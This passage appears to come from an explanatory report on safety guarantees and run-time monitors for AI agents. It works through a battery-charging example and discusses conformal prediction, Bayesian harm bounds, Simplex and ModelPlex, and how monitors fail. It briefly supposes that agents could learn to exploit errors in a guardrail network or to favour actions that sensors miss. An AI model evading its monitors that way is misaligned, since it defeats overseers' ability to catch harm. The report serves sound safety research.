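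The guarantee is also an average over new days, so if one day in a thousand is hotter than 38 °C, a valid 99.9% band can fail on every such day. The engineers could make a separate band for hot days, but they would need data from 999 of them, which would take about a century to collect at ten a year. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), researchers have proved that a guarantee for each condition is impossible if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

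Lastly, the days have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. They aren't, because the battery ages, so tomorrow's cells will be older than any in the record, and because hot days come in runs.

### The scenario approach

Conformal prediction requires the engineers to fix the policy before they collect the runs. The scenario approach, which Lindemann and colleagues contrast with it, lets them choose the policy using the same data. They collect N days of weather and prices and pick the most profitable policy that keeps every cell below 45 °C on all N days. The bound then depends on how many numbers they could adjust.

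| Adjustable numbers in the policy | Days needed for one in a thousand, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 15,700 |

These figures hold for convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable policies is also acceptable. With one adjustable number, the rule of three gives the number of days required. The other rows require more days because more adjustable numbers allow more freedom in selecting a policy. The extra days account for the optimizer's curse for simple policies, but a neural network has far too many adjustable numbers for the standard bound.

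The daily records contain only the weather and prices. If the engineers use the world model to calculate how hot the cells would have become on those days, the method bounds the risk from unusual weather but does not account for any error in the heat equations.

### The Bayesian harm bound

The methods so far treat the battery as a source of repeated trials. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a weighted list of theories, as in Bengio's approach to world models. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

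The first result assumes independent data from fixed conditions. The method multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then selects the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the selected theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The second result drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it. P* is the true theory's weight before any data came in. If c is less than q · P*, then with probability at least 1 − q, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one predicted by the kept theories.

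Misleading data can lower the true theory's weight. The proof relies on the reciprocal of that weight not rising on average when the true theory generates the data. By a standard inequality, the probability that the weight ever falls below q · P* is then at most q. If it never falls that low, the true theory stays on the list, so the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

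The earlier example had three theories about the battery, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 10 violations per million days. With c at 0.05, all three stay on the list and the bound is 10 violations per million days. With c at 0.2, the third theory drops out and the bound is 0.5, below the weighted average of 1.21.

The engineers therefore need a small c. If each theory started with a weight of 1/3, a c of 0.05 leaves just over a 15% chance that the bound fails. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires a c below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps theories on the list that the data have almost ruled out. A single far-fetched theory that the cells will explode could then keep the battery idle for years.

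Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated game. In each round, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked any option whose estimated risk was too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small c prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost everything, while a c near 1 led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

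That is modest support for the method, and it comes from a game in which the true theory was always on the list. The theorem requires this, because if P* is zero, no c is small enough. In an example adapted from the paper, a coin is fair, but the list contains only two theories, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. As the tosses continue, each theory's weight repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1. At times even the cautious list contains only the 0.4 theory, so if heads means harm, the bound is then too low.

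If the data are independent and no theory on the list is true, the weight moves to the theories that fit the data best. For the battery, that might be a theory that predicts ordinary temperatures very well but leaves out fan failures. Data from a working sensor also can't distinguish a theory about when a cell is too hot from a theory about when the sensor reports that it is too hot, because the two make the same predictions until the sensor fails. A small enough c still keeps both theories on the list.

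Bengio and colleagues name further open problems, including how to compute the weights, how to limit overcaution, and how to allow for errors in a neural network that approximates the bound. An agent might learn to find those errors.

Later work from Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, addresses a different risk, that a network could cause serious harm through a coordinated pattern of underestimating that harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained to approximate the Bayesian weights without any reward for the effects of its answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a network that causes harm in this way. But they measure safety against the Bayesian probabilities, not the true ones, and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.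 LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also states that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

### When conditions change

The rule of three, conformal prediction and the scenario approach all assume that the future will resemble past observations. The second Bayesian result allows conditions to change, but only if a theory on the list describes the change correctly.

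Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. A neural network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph, and conformal prediction adds a set of possible values that should include the true one 90% of the time. The researchers calibrated the sets on computer-generated images and tested them on photographs of a physical model in a laboratory. The sets included the true value for 80.4% of the photographs in soft light and 66.0% of those in harsh light. In harsh light, 18.1% of the photographs got a set that looked normal but was wrong. (The rest of the misses were empty sets, which at least warn the operator.)

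Chenni and colleagues then used another network to make the calibration images look like the photographs. Coverage rose to about 93% in both kinds of light, but the sets became much larger. This method needed real photographs of the new conditions, though not the true positions in them, and it has no formal guarantee.

When conditions change, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of scores. For the battery's 99.9% band, a distance of 0.01 could raise the miss rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. But measuring the distance requires scores from the new conditions, which the engineers lack.

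If they can justify a limit on the distance in some other way, they can build it into the band. Suppose they accept a miss rate of 0.1% and are sure the distance is at most 0.05%. They then calibrate for a miss rate of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 days instead of 999. If the distance could be 0.1% or more, no finite band is safe. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a robust method of this general kind to allow for the gap between a generative model of the environment and the real distribution. They tested it in a simulator.

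Another extension gives the recorded days different weights to correct for what statisticians call covariate shift. If 1% of the recorded days were hot but 10% will be hot next year, each hot day counts ten times as much. This works if the engineers know the new proportions and the model's errors on a hot day follow the same distribution as before. It can't help with a 42 °C day if the record contains none.

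Changing the agent's policy also changes the conditions it operates in, and other people may respond to the change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines step-by-step policy updates with a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand such responses. For the battery, small updates would let the engineers collect new scores before the agent's behavior moves far from the behavior that produced the old ones, but a 99.9% band requires at least 999 days of data each time they restart the collection.

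## Checking the model while the agent runs

A run-time monitor is a program that compares observations with the world model while the agent runs and triggers a safe response when they disagree. Noticing that the battery has stopped behaving as predicted may take only minutes, while collecting data for a new error band can take years. A model that is wrong for part of the day may be good enough if the monitor detects any dangerous error in time to stop the agent.

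### A complex controller with a simple backup

Control engineers can already use a controller they can't verify. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, has a sophisticated main controller, a simpler backup controller with its own proof, and a monitor that switches control between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

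Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. In the example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding, removing or changing items, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

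A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. A Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the system would stay within its stability margin after the command, and rejects the command if it would not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

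In the battery, the AI agent would be the main controller, and the backup could be a short program that stops charging and runs the fans at full speed. Sha requires that faults in the main controller can't corrupt the backup, that the backup runs in time, and that it works despite every fault on an agreed list. If fan failure isn't on the list, the engineers may build a backup that needs working fans.

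Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA includes systems of this kind, in which a certificate would cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. The plan also includes tools that check whether incoming observations are consistent with the world model. Ammann calls these checks "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection.

A basic Simplex monitor guards against a bad controller by switching to a backup, but engineers use a model to work out which states the backup can handle. If that model is wrong, the monitor may switch too late.

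### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, check the model as well. They start from a model that engineers have proved safe and use a theorem prover to derive formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly during operation. In their main example, a controller sets the net flow of water into a tank that must never overflow. The proof allows any inflow f that satisfies

f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

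where x is the current water level, m is the maximum level and ε is the longest time between two decisions. Even the largest allowed inflow can only just fill the tank before the controller runs again. From such a model, ModelPlex derives three monitors:

| Monitor | What it checks in the tank | What a pass proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller monitor, before each command | Whether the chosen inflow is at most (m − x)/ε | The safety proof covers this command |
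| Prediction monitor, before each command | Whether the tank could overflow before the next check if the real inflow differed from the model's by up to a stated amount | The tank is safe until the next check, if the difference stays within that amount |
| Model monitor, at the next check | Whether the new level is possible in the model, given the old level, the inflow and the time elapsed | The tank is safe now, if it started safe and has passed every such check |

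The theorem about the model monitor guarantees safety only up to the present. If every observed change was possible in the model, the whole run was possible in the model, and the safety proof covers all such runs. The theorem doesn't show that the next change will also fit the model. The prediction monitor covers the time until the next check, so the tank is still safe when the model monitor finds a mismatch, and the backup can take over.

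These results rest on several assumptions:

- The sensors measure every quantity that changes in the model, and any sensor error stays within a known bound that the model includes.
- Between checks, the real system departs from the model by at most a stated amount.
- Checks are never more than ε apart.

Mitsch and Platzer say that nobody can guarantee safety if the real system can depart from the model without limit. The monitors would still detect a mismatch at the next check, but the backup might not be able to keep the system safe.

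The backup also needs care, because ModelPlex takes it from the verified model and the monitor triggers it when that model has turned out to be wrong. In a simulation of the tank, an unexpected inflow began at 12 seconds and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The controller monitor alone would have missed the problem, since there was nothing wrong with the commands. The backup, draining the tank, worked because the extra inflow was small. A backup is more trustworthy if its proof relies on simpler facts than the main proof, such as the fact that an idle cell at moderate temperatures cools down.

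The formulas must also be translated correctly into machine code. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware. The remaining question is whether the physical environment matches its model, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

### How much margin the battery needs

Suppose a fault that the model omits adds 0.1 °C a minute to the hottest cell. The monitor compares the measured temperature with a prediction made when charging began, and sounds an alarm when they differ by 1 °C, which takes ten minutes. Shutting down takes another five minutes, during which the fault adds 0.5 °C, so the cell ends up 1.5 °C above the prediction. The certificate must therefore show that the predicted temperature never exceeds 43.5 °C.

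The margin also has to cover sensor error and the time between checks. In general, it must be at least

d + s + r(h + τ),

where d is the alarm threshold, s the largest sensor error, r the fastest rate at which the fault can add heat, h the time between checks and τ the shutdown time. If the sensor can read 0.5 °C too low and the checks are a minute apart, the margin is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 · 6 = 2.1 °C.

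The result depends heavily on r. The next table leaves out sensor error and assumes that the fault begins just after a check.

| Heat the fault adds per minute | Alarm after | Excess at the end of shutdown | Highest safe prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 °C | 100 minutes | 1.05 °C | 43.95 °C |
| 0.1 °C | 10 minutes | 1.5 °C | 43.5 °C |
| 1 °C | 1 minute | 6 °C | 39 °C |
| 5 °C | 1 minute | 30 °C | 15 °C |

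A margin of a degree or two is practical, but the battery would be useless if it had to stay below 15 °C. The operator therefore has to justify a limit on r, which means making a claim about faults that nobody has identified.

Lowering the alarm threshold would reduce the margin, but would cause false alarms once the threshold fell within the range of ordinary errors. Engineers could use a conformal error band to set the threshold. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses conformal calibration to limit missed alarms, though the basic limit assumes that operation resembles the recorded runs.

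The monitor's prediction also has to run long enough for a slow fault to add up. If the monitor made a new prediction from the latest reading every minute, the difference would be only 0.1 °C each time, and the alarm would never sound.

A simple alarm at 44 °C would need no prediction, but it would leave less time. Suppose the predicted temperature is a steady 41 °C and a fault adds 0.25 °C a minute. The model-based monitor sounds its alarm at 42 °C, and the cell peaks at 43.25 °C at the end of the five-minute shutdown. With the simple alarm, the cell peaks at 45.25 °C.

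### When an alarm can prevent harm

The formula for the margin works only under three conditions, any of which can fail: the error must show up in something the sensors measure, it must show up early enough, and the backup must still be able to reach a safe state.

Sensor readings may not reveal an error at all, as when the battery's sensor sits on a cool part of the casing. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a landing aircraft whose monitor receives only the apparent positions of vehicles on the ground, so even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk. An agent penalised for alarms during training may also learn to favour actions whose effects the sensors miss.

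Checks reveal other errors too late to prevent harm. A short circuit inside a cell might heat it past 45 °C within seconds, so an alarm at the next check would not help. A wrong probability can also stay hidden until the harm occurs. If the model gives such short circuits a probability of one in a billion per day and the true rate is one in ten thousand, every reading can fit the model until a short circuit happens. Checking the model this way therefore leaves a serious gap in a guarantee about rare events.

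Sometimes the system can no longer reach a safe state. A very hot lithium-ion cell can keep heating itself after the power is off. The Schiaparelli lander's software detected a conflict between its sensors, but the lander could not stop in mid-descent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared failure of sensing, modelling or timing can make both the check and the fallback fail.

Delayed harm may meet none of the three conditions. Charging a lithium-ion cell in freezing weather can deposit metallic lithium inside it. The cell's temperature may look normal that day, but the deposits can cause a short circuit weeks later, and stopping the agent doesn't remove them. The operator has to prevent such an action before seeing any of its effects, and so has to rely on the model or on a fixed rule against charging in the cold.

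### Tests on learned controllers

ModelPlex needs a model in which each change is either possible or impossible. The battery's model instead gives probabilities, so one unlikely rise in temperature is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) monitor a type of certificate that includes the battery's table of bounds. If the certificate is valid, the table entry for the current state doesn't rise on average from one minute to the next.

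The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, repeatedly bets that the entry will rise, and raises an alarm if its total reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

To test this, they altered simulated equipment and did 50 runs for each change. One version of the monitor weights all past observations equally, and another gives more weight to those from similar states.

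| Change | Alarms with equal weights | Alarms with more weight on similar states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50, median delay 3,043 observations |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50, median delay 732 observations |
| Control input reduced by 5% | 19 | 16 |
| Control input reduced by 20% | 50, median delay 2,241 observations | 50, median delay 2,264 observations |

At one observation a minute, 3,043 observations take about two days, and even 732 take about 12 hours. The 5% reduction violated the certificate's condition at every step, yet both versions missed it in most runs. In tests with 16 learned controllers under altered conditions, the version that favours similar states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the version with equal weights did so in 11%. Some of the runs without an alarm may have had nothing to detect.

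Fewer false alarms mean longer delays. If the battery's monitor started afresh each day, a 5% limit would allow about 18 false shutdowns a year. To limit them to one a year, the monitor would have to wait until it had 365 units instead of 20, which takes about twice as long if the money grows by a steady percentage.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tested whether alarms prevent harm. They introduced faults into a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, for example by rotating its movement commands or pushing its hand, and counted how often the arm left a permitted workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. Before raising an alarm, the monitor could require more evidence early in a run ("patient"), the same amount throughout ("standard") or less early on ("impatient").

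| Monitor | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 46.1% |
| Patient | 10% | 36.1% |
| Standard | 10% | 22.2% |
| Impatient | 27% | 10.6% |

The impatient monitor cut unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180, and none of the runs without a fault set off an alarm. In many of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping also suited this task, because an arm with locked joints stays where it is.

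*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that a monitor that kept learning raised early alarms in 48% of failed runs on one set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 39% for one that didn't. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest successful run would have ended, so some of these alarms may have come after the robot could no longer recover. On successful runs, the false-alarm rate was 8–9% in most tests but 19–37% when several conditions changed at once.

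### Does monitoring make an imperfect model acceptable?

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI argue that the world model can be imperfect if a monitor watches for signs of error and switches the agent to a safe mode. This argument is strong for slow, visible faults in equipment that can safely stop. The battery's fan failures add 27 violations per million days. A monitor that misses at most one in 27 of them would reduce this to at most one per million days. By the rule of three, engineers could support that miss rate by switching off the fans in 81 tests where a cell would overheat without the monitor, provided the monitor succeeds in every test. These tests would take weeks, whereas testing the one-in-a-million limit directly would take thousands of years.

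At the miss rate of Cao and colleagues' best monitor, 19 in 83, the risk from fan failures would still be about six in a million per day. Engineers who know about fan failures can also add them to the model. Monitoring is most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of, because a cell that is warmer than predicted can set off the alarm whatever the cause. Nobody can calculate the miss rate for such faults, since they may be faster or harder to see than the ones in the tests.

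*Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing the whole response chain with delayed alerts, sensor faults, disabled monitors and missing backup controllers. It counts detection as evidence of protection only if a response is available in time. By that standard, monitoring adds much less for an agent that sends emails or orders chemicals, because stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already sent or bought.

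Designers can change some actions so that monitoring works better. The battery's agent could raise the charging power in small steps and wait after each one, so that an error in the heat equations shows up while the predicted temperature is off by only a fraction of a degree. Designers could also delay a purchasing agent's orders by a day to give a person time to cancel them.
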